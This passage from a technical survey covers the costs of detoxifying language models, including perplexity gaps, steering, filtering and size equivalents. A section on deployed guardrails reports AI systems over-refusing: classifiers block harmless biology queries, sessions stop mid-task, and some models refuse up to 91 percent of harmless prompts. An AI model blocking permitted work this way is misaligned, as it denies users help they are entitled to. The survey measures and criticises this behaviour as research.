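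The researchers prove that their rule gives the best balance between this score and a KL penalty for leaving the original distribution. This penalty, like the one in preference training, is averaged over the changed model's choices, so the proof does not cover human text. However, the factor in the formula is always between 1 and $e^{\beta}$, so no token's loss can rise by more than $\beta$ nats, whereas DExperts has no comparable limit.

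### Changing activations at every token

PPLM alters activations instead of probabilities. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) aims at the same Bayesian target as GeDi, $p(x\mid a)\propto p(x)\,p(a\mid x)$, where $a$ is the desired attribute. For each new token it takes the following steps:

1. The model processes the text so far and stores its activations.
2. A small classifier estimates from those activations how toxic the text is.
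3. The method calculates which small change in the stored activations would most reduce the estimate, and makes it. Gehman and colleagues repeated this ten times per token.
4. The model predicts the next token from the changed activations. The method combines this prediction $\hat p$ with the original $p$ as $\hat p^{\,\gamma}p^{\,1-\gamma}$ and renormalises.

Scoring held-out text means repeating all of this at every position. Gehman and colleagues took 14 seconds to generate a continuation of at most 20 tokens, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. At 0.7 seconds per token, a test set of a million tokens would take about eight days. Large models also need more hardware. Wang and colleagues report that their 530-billion-parameter model needs 16 GPUs to generate text but 280 to calculate the changes in step 3.

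PPLM reduces toxicity inconsistently. It had the lowest toxicity in the 2020 study of GPT-2, but with Liu and colleagues' larger model it left toxicity probability at 0.52. Its output perplexity still rose to 32.58, almost the same as with DExperts.

*Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a lighter method, UDDIA, which uses PPLM's classifier but changes only the bias terms in the model's upper layers. A bias term is a list of numbers that a layer adds to its activations, so changing it amounts to adding a vector. If the perplexity of a generated passage is above a threshold, UDDIA starts again and changes fewer layers.

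An appendix to the paper compares the methods on WikiText-2. The table lists those results next to output perplexities for the same base model, GPT-2 Large.

| Method | Output perplexity | WikiText-2 perplexity | Loss gap on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.45 | 22.79 | 0 |
| UDDIA | 22.64 | 1,580 | 4.24 |
| DExperts | 32.41 | 45,707 | 7.60 |

UDDIA has better output perplexity than GPT-2, but its held-out perplexity on WikiText-2 is 69 times worse. This is partly because UDDIA rejects passages with high perplexity and restarts. Output perplexity is therefore not an independent check on a method that selects for it. In a smaller test, output perplexity was 22.4 with restarts and 47.1 without them. Restarts cannot happen on held-out text, because the model generates nothing, so the WikiText-2 figure measures UDDIA at full strength and somewhat overstates how much it harms the model's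 predictions in normal use.

The DExperts perplexity is close to that of uniform guessing, which would be 50,257, the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. DExperts still writes readable English, so its perplexity must be this high because it gives many of the tokens in the test text extremely low probabilities. A model that confidently favors the wrong tokens can give the right ones far lower probabilities than uniform guessing would. Yang and colleagues attribute the result to the experts' training on online comments, which pushes the combined prediction away from encyclopedia prose. Wang and colleagues found a much smaller gap with web-trained experts, which fits this explanation, although they also used a different model and test text.

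However, the figure of 45,707 doesn't establish how much DExperts raises perplexity in general. *DAPI* reports 58.18 for the same method, base model and corpus, a difference of 6.7 nats per token. Different strengths, experts or window lengths could all contribute. A perplexity means little without these settings when a method can push probabilities close to zero.

An extreme held-out perplexity can also reflect visible damage, as it did for A-INLP, which targets social bias by removing information about gender or race from the output distribution. When Yang and colleagues tested it on the smallest GPT-2, it raised WikiText-2 perplexity from 40 to 3,622 at one strength, to 39,656 at a slightly higher one, and to 117 million at the strength it had learned. Output perplexity on simple prompts was a moderate 17.6, compared with 10.8 for GPT-2, but one sample called a woman "highly experienced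 highly skilled experienced highly experienced highly skilled". Output perplexity did not reflect this obvious repetition.

For dialect, output perplexity can give the opposite result to held-out perplexity. The held-out tests by Xu and colleagues found much greater damage to African American English than to standard English. Yang and colleagues measured output perplexity by giving GPT-2 Large 2,019 pairs of prompts in standard and African American English. DExperts raised the perplexity of the continuations from 26.6 to 33.8 for standard English and from 60.2 to 73.1 for African American English. These are rises in log perplexity of 0.24 and 0.19 nats, so the dialect seems to suffer slightly less. UDDIA more than halved output perplexity on the dialect prompts, to 28.2. A likely reason is that the models answered in more standard English, which the scorer predicts better.

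### Fixed steering vectors and damped neurons

PPLM and UDDIA calculate a new change for every token. Later methods calculate the change once and reuse it, so generation and held-out scoring are nearly as fast as with the original model.

Inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and others introduced in 2023 to make models more truthful, adds a fixed vector to the output of selected attention heads, the components that move information between positions. Activation addition, from the same year, takes the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate", and adds it at one layer. Both have the form

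$$h' = h + c\,v$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $v$ the direction and $c$ the strength. AurA, which researchers at Apple published in 2024, damps neurons instead. For each neuron it measures the probability $q$ that the neuron is more active on a random toxic sentence than on a random harmless one. Neurons with $q$ above 0.5 have their activation multiplied by $2(1-q)$. A neuron that cannot tell the two kinds of sentence apart stays as it was, one with $q=0.9$ keeps a fifth of its activation, and a perfect detector of toxicity falls silent.

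Adding a vector shifts the activations at every token, even in harmless text, while damping a neuron changes nothing where the neuron is inactive. Damping should therefore barely raise the loss on harmless text, provided the neuron responds only to toxicity. If it also responds to slang or to words for minorities, the loss will rise on text containing them, and the average loss over Wikipedia articles will not show this increase.

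To score web text, the researcher applies the vector or the damping at the same layers and strength as in use. The token positions should also match, but some implementations add the vector only to tokens the model generates and others only to the prompt, and a held-out document has neither. One solution is to split each document in two, treat the first part as the prompt and the second as the model's text, apply the change accordingly, and count the loss only on the second part.

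The loss should rise slowly at first and then faster. For small $c$, the curvature argument from fine-tuning also applies to activations, so the extra loss grows roughly with $c^{2}$. In the 2025 steering experiments by Li, Chen and colleagues, each point of toxicity reduction added more loss as steering got stronger in the model trained only on C4. Weak steering lowered the toxicity score by 6.4 points and added 0.03 nats of loss, while going from medium to strong steering lowered it by another 7.1 points and added 0.16 nats.

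The approximation fails when steering is very strong. Most models rescale their activations before the next layer uses them, so a large enough steering vector makes the information about the text negligible. The model then makes almost the same prediction whatever the preceding text, and the loss levels off at a high value. The toxicity score may still look excellent, because a model that repeats a few harmless words produces nothing toxic. Output perplexity may not reveal the problem either, so researchers should also count distinct words in the output.

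A control run takes little compute because it needs no training. To test an added vector, the researcher adds a random vector of the same length at the same layers and positions. To test damping, the researcher applies the same factors to randomly chosen neurons with similar average activity. Several random draws give a range, since a single direction may happen to be harmless. If the toxicity vector raises held-out loss by 0.12 and random vectors raise it by about 0.10, most of the increase comes from disturbing the model at all, and a smaller change or a different layer may avoid it. If random vectors raise it by only 0.01, the model also uses the toxicity direction to predict ordinary text, and reducing the vector's strength would shrink the increase but also give up some of the detoxification.

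## Filtering whole outputs

Some systems check the model's finished text and leave its probabilities unchanged. In rejection sampling, the model generates a complete text and a classifier scores it for toxicity. If the score is too high, the system discards the text and has the model generate another. In best-of-K sampling, the model always generates K texts, and the system returns the one with the lowest toxicity score.

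Wang and colleagues filtered the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter model. They drew up to four continuations of each prompt, stopped at the first non-toxic one, and returned the least toxic if all four were toxic. Toxicity probability fell from 59 to 39 percent, while perplexity stayed at 10.18. When they added the filter to the model fine-tuned on self-generated text, toxicity probability fell from 37 to 21 percent and perplexity stayed at 11.19.

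The filter could not have changed the perplexity, because perplexity was measured on the model without the filter. It would have been 10.18 no matter which outputs the filter rejected.

The method works well on most prompts, though it can take four times the compute. Welbl and colleagues used a similar filter on continuations of up to 100 tokens from their model trained on all of C4. Toxicity probability fell from 0.37 to 0.02 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.86 to 0.29 on toxic ones, close to what their strictest pretraining filter achieved (0.04 and 0.24). Human raters found the text as grammatical and comprehensible as the unfiltered text. Toxic prompts are harder because all four attempts can fail. If a prompt draws toxic text half the time, all four attempts fail one time in 16, and at least one of 25 filtered continuations will be toxic 80 percent of the time.

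### The likelihood of the whole system

An appendix to Welbl and colleagues' paper derives the probability that a filtered system produces a given document $x$. Suppose the model writes $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and the filter accepts it with probability $c(x)$. Each attempt then ends with the system accepting $x$ with probability $p(x)\,c(x)$. If $Z$ is the overall acceptance rate, an attempt fails with probability $1-Z$ and the system tries again. Adding up all the attempts gives

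$$p_{\text{system}}(x)=p(x)\,c(x)\left[1+(1-Z)+(1-Z)^2+\dots\right]=\frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x p(x)\,c(x)$$

For a document of $n$ tokens, the loss gap is therefore

$$\Delta L(x)=\frac{\ln Z-\ln c(x)}{n}$$

The simplest filter accepts every text with a toxicity score at or below a threshold and accepts the others with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$, which prevents an endless loop on prompts that produce only toxic text. The algorithm printed in the paper reverses the inequality and accepts texts that score at or above the threshold, so it would keep the toxic texts and discard the rest. The surrounding explanation describes the intended rule, and the proof holds for both versions.

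The proof needs only two facts. $Z$ is at most 1, so $\ln Z$ is at most zero, and $c(x)$ is at least $\varepsilon$. It follows that

$$\Delta L(x)\le\frac{-\ln\varepsilon}{n}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and 500 tokens, the loss can rise by at most 0.018 nats per token, which is under 2 percent in perplexity. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-8}$ only doubles this limit. The limit is low because the filter acts once per document, whereas a method that acts on single tokens can add loss at every position. For a 20-token tweet, the limit with $\varepsilon=0.0001$ is 0.46 nats per token. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, there is no limit, and one rejected document makes perplexity infinite, as with word banning.

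To score a real system, a researcher runs the filter on every held-out document, adds $-\ln c(x)$ to the model's total loss on it, and estimates $Z$ from the share of the model's own texts that pass. Leaving out $Z$ gives an upper bound on the loss. If the system shows a refusal message instead of trying again, this bound is the exact loss on ordinary text, because all the rejected probability goes to the refusal.

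### What a small loss gap can hide

Suppose a filter rejects every text that mentions women, with $\varepsilon=0.0001$. Assume that 30 percent of documents in the test set and the model's output mention women, and that every document has 500 tokens. About one in 23,000 of the system's texts would then mention a woman, but the loss would rise by only 0.018 nats per token on documents about women and fall by 0.0007 on the others. Overall it would rise by 0.005, which would raise a perplexity of 10.18 to 10.23. The weakest vocabulary shift in the 2020 check on GPT-2 had the same loss gap.

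A small loss gap does not show that the filter did little damage. Reporting the rise in loss per document makes the damage easier to see, because the total loss on each document about women rises by 8.9 nats.

Welbl and colleagues urge similar caution about filtered pretraining. If a model matched its training data perfectly, training a new model on the first model's filtered output would be equivalent to filtering the training data. A perfect copy of the filtered system would have the same small loss gap and the same biases.

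### A perfect filter as a reference point

The same formula gives the loss gap for a filter that makes no mistakes. Such a filter has the same effect as exactly following the steering rule that GeDi approximates, so the loss on non-toxic text falls slightly. Every non-toxic document has $c(x)=1$, and its loss changes by $\ln Z/n$, which is negative because the filter redistributes the probability of toxic text among the non-toxic texts. For 20-token continuations of a prompt that draws toxic text half the time, the loss falls by 0.035 nats per token.

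Removing toxicity therefore need not, in principle, make a model worse at predicting other text. When a detoxified model has a higher loss on non-toxic text, the cause must be something about the method, such as classifier errors or a narrow training corpus.

Welbl and colleagues' pretraining experiment can be roughly compared with this ideal. Their filter kept 57 percent of C4 at a threshold of 0.1. Applying the same threshold to the unfiltered model's outputs should lower the loss on documents that score below it by about 0.001 nats per token, if the documents average 500 tokens and the outputs have a similar distribution of scores to C4. Retraining on the filtered corpus raised the loss on those documents by 0.02 nats per token. Both approaches use the same classifier scores, so the classifier's mistakes cannot explain the difference, which probably comes from training on less text or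 from variation between training runs.

### Best-of-K sampling

In best-of-K sampling, the system returns $x$ only if the other $K-1$ texts have higher scores. Let $F(x)$ be the share of the model's own texts that score no higher than $x$. If there are no ties, $Z$ is $1/K$ and

$$p_{\text{system}}(x)=K\,p(x)\left[1-F(x)\right]^{K-1}$$

With four samples, a document with a median score becomes half as likely. One that scores higher than 90 percent of the model's texts becomes 250 times less likely, even if its score is only 0.2 and nobody would call it toxic. A threshold of 0.5 would accept both. Best-of-K sampling has no lowest acceptance probability, so the bound above does not apply. If a researcher estimates $F$ from a sample of the model's texts, any held-out document that scores above all of them gets a probability of zero.

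Wang and colleagues' combined rule is gentler. If the filter rejects a share $r$ of the model's texts, the same reasoning gives

$$p_{\text{system}}(x)=\begin{cases}p(x)\,\dfrac{1-r^4}{1-r}&\text{if the filter accepts }x\\[2ex]4\,p(x)\left[1-F(x)\right]^3&\text{if it rejects }x\end{cases}$$

If $r$ is 5 percent, documents have 500 tokens, and the held-out documents have the same range of scores as the model's own, the loss rises by about 0.001 nats per token, which would change the reported perplexity from 10.18 to 10.19. Scoring the whole system is the correct procedure, but readers would have learned almost nothing from the result about what the filter removed.

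Welbl and colleagues calculated upper bounds for both kinds of filter on the BOLD sentences about actors and ethnic groups, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$. Under a threshold rule, each rejected sentence adds 18.4 nats and the others add nothing, so the bounds can be converted into rejection rates. The last column gives these rates, assuming sentences average 25 tokens.

| Filter | Upper bound on loss gap, lowest to highest group | Implied share of sentences rejected |
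|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.2 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0 to 1% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 0.00 to 0.03 | 0 to 4% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 3 to 7% |
| Threshold 0.01 | 0.21 to 0.30 | 29 to 41% |
| Best of four | 0.09 to 0.13 | – |

The true gaps are smaller. For best-of-four sampling, including $Z$ would subtract about 0.055 at this sentence length, roughly half the bound.

The rejection rates are much easier to interpret than the loss gaps. At a threshold of 0.05, the bound is 0.05 for sentences about African Americans and 0.02 for sentences about Asian Americans. Although both bounds are small, they imply that the filter rejects sentences about African Americans roughly two to four times as often as those about Asian Americans, allowing for rounding.

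### Measuring rejection rates and coverage

The most useful measure of a filtered system's side cost is the share of harmless texts it rejects, broken down by topic and dialect. Measuring this on human-written text requires only the filter, not the language model. With 1,000 documents per group, a rejection rate of 3 percent has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

Coverage is the range of subjects and styles the system still produces. To measure it, a researcher generates several thousand texts from the same prompts with and without the filter, and counts how many mention each group or use each dialect. This detects whether the filter steers the system away from African American English and minority identities, a problem Xu and colleagues warned about.

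Somebody should also read a sample of the rejected texts. One member of Welbl's team read 50 flagged continuations and judged 32 percent to be false positives, 34 percent toxic and the rest unclear. Perspective API gave scores of about 0.9 to harmless passages about a pale ale, truffle oil and double bass lessons. Several probably scored so high because they contain words such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", which begin with the letters of an ethnic slur. Some cases have no right answer, and raters were unsure whether satire, war reporting and quoted insults should count as toxic.

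The choice of harmless text strongly affects the result. XSTest, a common test set, consists of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.8 percent on XSTest for its own classifier. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measures the percentage of harmful inputs a classifier blocks minus the percentage of harmless inputs it blocks. For one classifier, the difference was 87 points with ordinary harmless text but only 22 with harmless text chosen to be difficult. A report should therefore include results for both kinds of harmless text.

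### Over-blocking in deployed systems

Many chat services screen requests, answers or both with separate classifiers, often called guardrails. These mostly target dangerous help rather than rudeness, but over-blocking reduces coverage in the same way. *PGuard* (2026) tested several versions of a new guardrail on real, harmless text traffic. On average, the versions blocked 3.7 to 5.1 percent of requests and 2.3 to 2.8 percent of answers. If a guardrail has an independent 2.5 percent chance of blocking each harmless answer, a conversation with 20 such answers has about a 40 percent chance of at least one interruption.

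Classifiers that work well on prompts can fail on final answers. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models on prompts, reasoning and final answers. PolyGuard-8B did well on prompts, wrongly blocking 9.1 percent of safe ones and missing 9.6 percent of unsafe ones. On final answers, its F1 score was only 30 percent. F1 combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of blocks that were correct. At every stage, the ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content.

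Average rates can also hide a topic that a system blocks almost completely. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average. But *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries. The classifiers check for both restricted requests and harmful outputs, and blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests triggered the classifiers and that some sessions stopped mid-task. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. The classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

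The successor model allows a rare comparison of one model under two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the generally available Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users, scored 60.9 percent. When a cybersecurity task triggered the safeguards, a weaker model finished it. Testing only the underlying model would have missed the 5-point difference, just as Wang and colleagues' perplexity measurement missed the effect of their filter.

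In biology benchmarks, models that refuse dangerous prompts at similar rates can differ widely in how many harmless ones they refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 47 sets of three prompts, and the prompts in each set frame the task the same way but differ in biological risk. Nine models refused at least 95 percent of the clearly dangerous prompts. According to the *RefusalBench* results page, those nine refused between 3 percent (Grok 4.20) and 91 percent (Kimi K2.6) of the harmless ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the prompts cautious models wrongly refused mostly concerned topics close to dangerous ones, so a test set of elementary biology questions would miss most of the over-blocking.

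These benchmarks count every refusal, whether it comes from a filter or from the model's own training. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* attributes two-thirds of the refusals it analysed to filters that blocked the request before the model could respond, and the other third to the model. Retraining the model would not have prevented the filter refusals.

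## Judging how much a rise matters

The loss gaps reported so far run from 0.005 nats per token, for a weak vocabulary shift, to more than 7, for DExperts in one test on Wikipedia articles. Those extremes are easy to judge, but a gap of 0.1, about what Wang and colleagues got from fine-tuning on self-generated text, is harder. It means a 10 percent rise in perplexity, which doesn't by itself show whether anyone would notice the difference.

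### Converting a rise into lost model size

Larger models predict text better, so a researcher can express a loss gap as the size of the unmodified model that would predict the text equally well. This takes two unmodified models, one with a lower loss than the changed model and one with a higher loss. Over a short range, loss falls in a nearly straight line as the logarithm of model size grows, so interpolation gives the equivalent size:

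$$\ln N_{\text{equivalent}} = \ln N_{\text{small}} + \frac{L_{\text{small}}-L_{\text{changed}}}{L_{\text{small}}-L_{\text{large}}}\left(\ln N_{\text{large}}-\ln N_{\text{small}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $L$ is the loss on the same test text.

Welbl and colleagues trained an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters alongside their 1.4-billion-parameter models. Its loss on C4 was 2.62, compared with 2.37 for the larger unfiltered model. Their 0.1 filter gave a loss of 2.48, which is 56 percent of the way from the small model's loss to the large one's and corresponds to a model with about 0.8 billion parameters. By this measure, the filter raised the loss about as much as removing 40 percent of the parameters would. The mildest filter's loss corresponds to a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The strictest filter gave a loss of 2.66, slightly worse than the 417-million-parameter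 model's, so its equivalent size falls outside the range between the two unfiltered models.

These figures are approximate. The paper gives two values for the large unfiltered model's loss, and using the other (2.40) raises the 0.1 filter's equivalent from 0.8 to 0.9 billion.

The same rise in loss also corresponds to a larger proportional cut in size when the model is larger. In Wang and colleagues' family of unmodified models, each halving of size raises loss by 0.20 nats per token between 126 and 357 million parameters, 0.14 between 357 million and 1.3 billion, 0.10 between 1.3 and 8.3 billion, and 0.04 between 8.3 and 530 billion. Welbl and colleagues' two models, which span nearly the same range as 357 million to 1.3 billion, also give 0.14. A rise of 0.1 nats per token therefore gives a 1.3-billion-parameter model the loss of a 0.8-billion-parameter one, but gives a 530-billion-parameter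 model the loss of one with about 84 billion.

The flattening is expected, because researchers usually find that loss depends on size roughly as

$$L(N)\approx E + A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants and $E$ is the loss that would remain for a model of unlimited size, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. As the loss approaches $E$, even a huge increase in size gains little. Developers in 2022 also tended to train their largest models on too little text for their size, which flattens the curve further.

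The two reference models should therefore come from the same family as the changed model, with the same tokeniser, training text and number of training tokens. Many current families don't meet these conditions, because their developers train the small models for an unusually long time or on the outputs of larger ones. A developer with only one model size can use checkpoints saved during pretraining instead. If the detoxified model has the same loss as the checkpoint from 70 percent through pretraining, the intervention raised the loss by as much as the last 30 percent of pretraining had lowered it.

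### Where the size equivalent breaks down

An equivalent size describes how well the model predicts one kind of text, and it may not match the model's other abilities. Wang and colleagues tested every model on nine tasks, including reading comprehension, common sense and drawing inferences, without worked examples. The average accuracy on these tasks gives a second equivalent size. The table gives both sizes for fine-tuning on non-toxic web documents and for fine-tuning on self-generated text.

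| Original size | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Equivalent size by perplexity | Equivalent size by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | Web text | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.34 billion | 0.35 billion |
| 357 million | Own text | 50.0% | 49.3% | 0.26 billion | 0.29 billion |
| 1.3 billion | Web text | 54.3% | 54.7% | 1.2 billion | no loss |
| 1.3 billion | Own text | 54.3% | 54.4% | 0.8 billion | no loss |
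| 8.3 billion | Web text | 60.0% | 59.1% | 6.6 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 8.3 billion | Own text | 60.0% | 59.1% | 3.4 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 530 billion | Web text | 64.6% | 63.4% | 31 billion | 180 billion |
| 530 billion | Own text | 64.6% | 62.6% | 8.3 billion | 90 billion |

The two equivalents roughly agree for the 357-million-parameter model but differ widely for the largest, which has 530 billion parameters. After detoxification by training on its own text, the largest model had a perplexity of 7.86, the same as the unmodified 8.3-billion-parameter model, but its accuracy was higher, at 62.6 percent compared with 60.0 percent. Anyone who reported only the first equivalent would conclude that detoxification had destroyed 98 percent of the model's value.

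The estimate of 90 billion is very uncertain. Wang and colleagues tested no model between 8.3 and 530 billion parameters, so the estimate comes from a straight line drawn across that 64-fold range. A change of half a percentage point in accuracy in either direction would move it to about 55 or 140 billion, but no plausible error would bring it near 8.3 billion.

Detoxifying the 1.3-billion-parameter model raised its perplexity by 10 percent but did not lower its accuracy. It scored 54.4 percent, while an unmodified model with the same perplexity would have scored about 52.7 percent, by interpolation. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments raised perplexity by 13 percent, and the resulting model scored 54.6 percent.

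A smaller model predicts text worse largely because it knows less. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of documents can also raise the loss, but by shifting probability towards the style of those documents while leaving most of the knowledge in place. Many task scores don't change when this happens. In a multiple-choice test, for example, the software compares the probabilities of the supplied answers. If training halves the probability of every answer, the loss on each rises by 0.69 nats, but the model still picks the same one.

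Perplexity is much better for ranking versions of a single model. Wang and colleagues detoxified the 530-billion-parameter model in six ways, and the versions with larger loss gaps generally lost more accuracy.

| Version of the 530-billion-parameter model | Loss gap | Accuracy lost, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Web text, adapter | 0.065 | 0.9 |
| Own text, adapter | 0.141 | 1.3 |
| Web text, all weights | 0.155 | 1.2 |
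| Own text, all weights | 0.226 | 2.0 |
| Own text, twice as many documents | 0.234 | 2.6 |
| Own text, five epochs | 0.429 | 5.8 |

Each 0.1-nat rise in loss from fine-tuning came with a drop of roughly 1 point in task accuracy. Between the unmodified 530-billion-parameter model and the 8.3-billion one, accuracy fell about 2 points per 0.1 nats, so a rise in loss from fine-tuning harmed accuracy about half as much as an equal rise from using a smaller model.

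That ratio varies. In the 8.3-billion-parameter model, loss gaps of 0.033 and 0.125 both came with a drop of 0.9 points. When the intervention is severe enough, the two measures agree. For example, DExperts left the 1.3-billion-parameter model worse than the 126-million-parameter one on both.

### Comparing methods at equal toxicity

Most detoxification methods have a setting that trades higher perplexity for lower toxicity, such as a steering strength, a filter threshold or the number of training steps. Comparing two methods at one setting each usually shows only that one was applied more strongly.

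Wang and colleagues' tests of methods that train fewer weights illustrate the problem. They continued training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on non-toxic web documents, using adapters of three sizes and prefixes of three lengths. Before this training, the model had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.57 and a perplexity of 10.18.

| What the researchers trained | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Loss gap |
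|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.47 | 10.40 | 0.021 |
| Adapter, size 1,024 | 0.48 | 10.39 | 0.020 |
| Adapter, size 512 | 0.49 | 10.36 | 0.018 |
| Adapter, size 256 | 0.49 | 10.34 | 0.016 |
| Prefix, length 128 | 0.51 | 10.35 | 0.017 |
| Prefix, length 256 | 0.51 | 10.45 | 0.026 |
| Prefix, length 512 | 0.52 | 10.56 | 0.037 |

The smallest adapter has the lowest perplexity in the table, but it removed less toxicity than training all the weights did. Both results could lie on the same trade-off curve, so stopping full fine-tuning a little earlier might have given the adapter's figures. The shortest prefix has almost the same loss gap as the smallest adapter but higher toxicity, and the longer prefixes are worse on both measures. Prefix tuning is therefore not the better choice here, however one weighs safety against general ability.

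To compare methods fairly, a researcher runs each at four or five strengths, plots the loss gap against toxicity, and joins the points for each method. The vertical distance between two curves at a given toxicity is the extra loss one method causes for the same benefit. If a developer has a toxicity target, the best method has the smallest loss gap at that target. If the target falls between the toxicity levels measured at two strengths, running the method at an intermediate strength is safer than interpolating.

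For the 530-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues drew such curves from checkpoints after one, three and five epochs. Their main web collection had three times as many documents as the self-generated set, so they included a curve for 50,000 web documents to match the self-generated set's size. After one epoch, self-generated text gave substantially lower toxicity at the same perplexity. The results after three epochs are weaker evidence for self-generated text, because its lower toxicity came with higher perplexity.

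Curves can also cross. When Li, Chen and colleagues steered models trained with and without 4chan posts, the 4chan model's advantage on RealToxicityPrompts disappeared at low toxicity, so the better model depended on how much toxicity the developer would tolerate.

A single ratio, such as points of toxicity removed per nat of added loss, doesn't show how much a rise matters. The first reductions in toxicity usually add the least loss per point, so the ratio favours whichever method its developers ran at the weakest setting. In Schick and colleagues' experiments, self-debiasing removed about 2,600 percentage points of toxic continuations per nat at its weakest setting and about 160 at its strongest, even though the strongest setting halved the number of toxic continuations.

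The toxicity axis needs as much care as the loss axis. All points must use the same classifier version and number of continuations per prompt. If a method uses that classifier to choose its training data, its curve may look better than it should. Human ratings are a useful check on the classifier. Across 19 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the average human toxicity rating and the classifier's, so ranking those models by human ratings instead would change their order little. Even when model averages agree this closely, the classifier can misjudge many individual texts, as Welbl and colleagues found in heavily detoxified output.

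### What human readers notice

Welbl and colleagues asked people to judge whether their models' continuations were grammatical and comprehensible. The raters saw almost no difference between the unfiltered model and the filtered ones. Yet the strictest filter had raised perplexity by 34 percent and lowered accuracy on LAMBADA from 50.1 to 34.9 percent.

LAMBADA consists of passages from novels, chosen so that people can guess the last word after reading the whole passage but not after reading the last sentence alone. It therefore tests whether a model uses information from further back. Ratings of short continuations mostly test local fluency, because a model can write a correct and comprehensible sentence using only the previous few words. The filter may also have removed much of the fiction from the training data, since books tend to have high toxicity scores. In that case, part of the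 drop would come from the model being less familiar with fiction, not from a weaker grasp of context. A similar test on passages from news or reference works would help separate these two causes.

Readers can also prefer text with higher perplexity. In *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, they preferred text with about twice the output perplexity of the alternative. A doubling is a rise of 0.69 nats per token, which would be alarming as a gap in held-out loss, but text can be readable even if the scoring model assigns it a low probability. The preference doesn't prove that the writing was good, since readers may have been reacting partly to its lower toxicity.

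Human ratings can miss damage because the sample is too small. Suppose detoxification lowers the share of continuations rated fluent from 85 to 80 percent. A study needs about 900 continuations from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5 percent significance level. Many detoxification studies collect about 100. A finding of "no significant difference in fluency" from a study of that size can rule out a collapse in fluency, but not a drop of five points.

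The choice of prompts matters too. If Xu and colleagues had used only standard English prompts, they would have missed the extra loss of quality after prompts in African American English.

Neither measure can replace the other. Perplexity covers everything in the test text, including words the model would rarely write, and is precise enough to detect a change of 1 percent. Ratings cover only what the model writes, which is what users read. When perplexity rises but ratings from a large enough sample stay the same, the most likely explanation is that the model has lost range, or accuracy over long stretches of text, but still writes fluently from sentence to sentence.

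### How well loss predicts ability

Perplexity matters as a side-cost measure mainly because models that predict text better tend to be better at other things. In Wang and colleagues' five unmodified models, task accuracy rose with every drop in loss, by 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points per 0.1 nats.

The strongest recent argument for a link between perplexity and capability is *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki. He describes modern AI as mostly harnessing what a model gains from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data, and he proposes perplexity as a shared measure of progress for developers and safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking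 results in mathematics.

On these figures, loss fell by 0.08 nats from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, less than the loss gap from fine-tuning on self-generated text. This does not show that such fine-tuning sets a model back by a generation. The OpenAI models are different base models, scored before any later training, while the fine-tuned model kept its task accuracy. The test texts also differ. Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, that OpenAI measured its models on held-out text from its own codebase. Code is far more predictable than web pages, so a given number of nats is a larger share of the total loss. The codebase also contains little of the text that models tend to predict less well after detoxification, such as dialect, fiction and forum arguments.

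Converting a gap into years of progress would be unreliable because the rate of progress changes. In the same analysis, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 nats a year from February 2026. Even if the texts were comparable, a gap of 0.095 nats would equal more than four years of progress at the first rate and about seven months at the second.

There are also doubts about the measurements. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) notes that the held-out set is small and that the figures may not correct for the new tokeniser OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. thezvi also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but doubts it. A detoxification check avoids the tokeniser problem, because the original and changed models normally share one.

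A more serious limitation is that models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports the following figures from Anthropic's reply to OpenAI. The index combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

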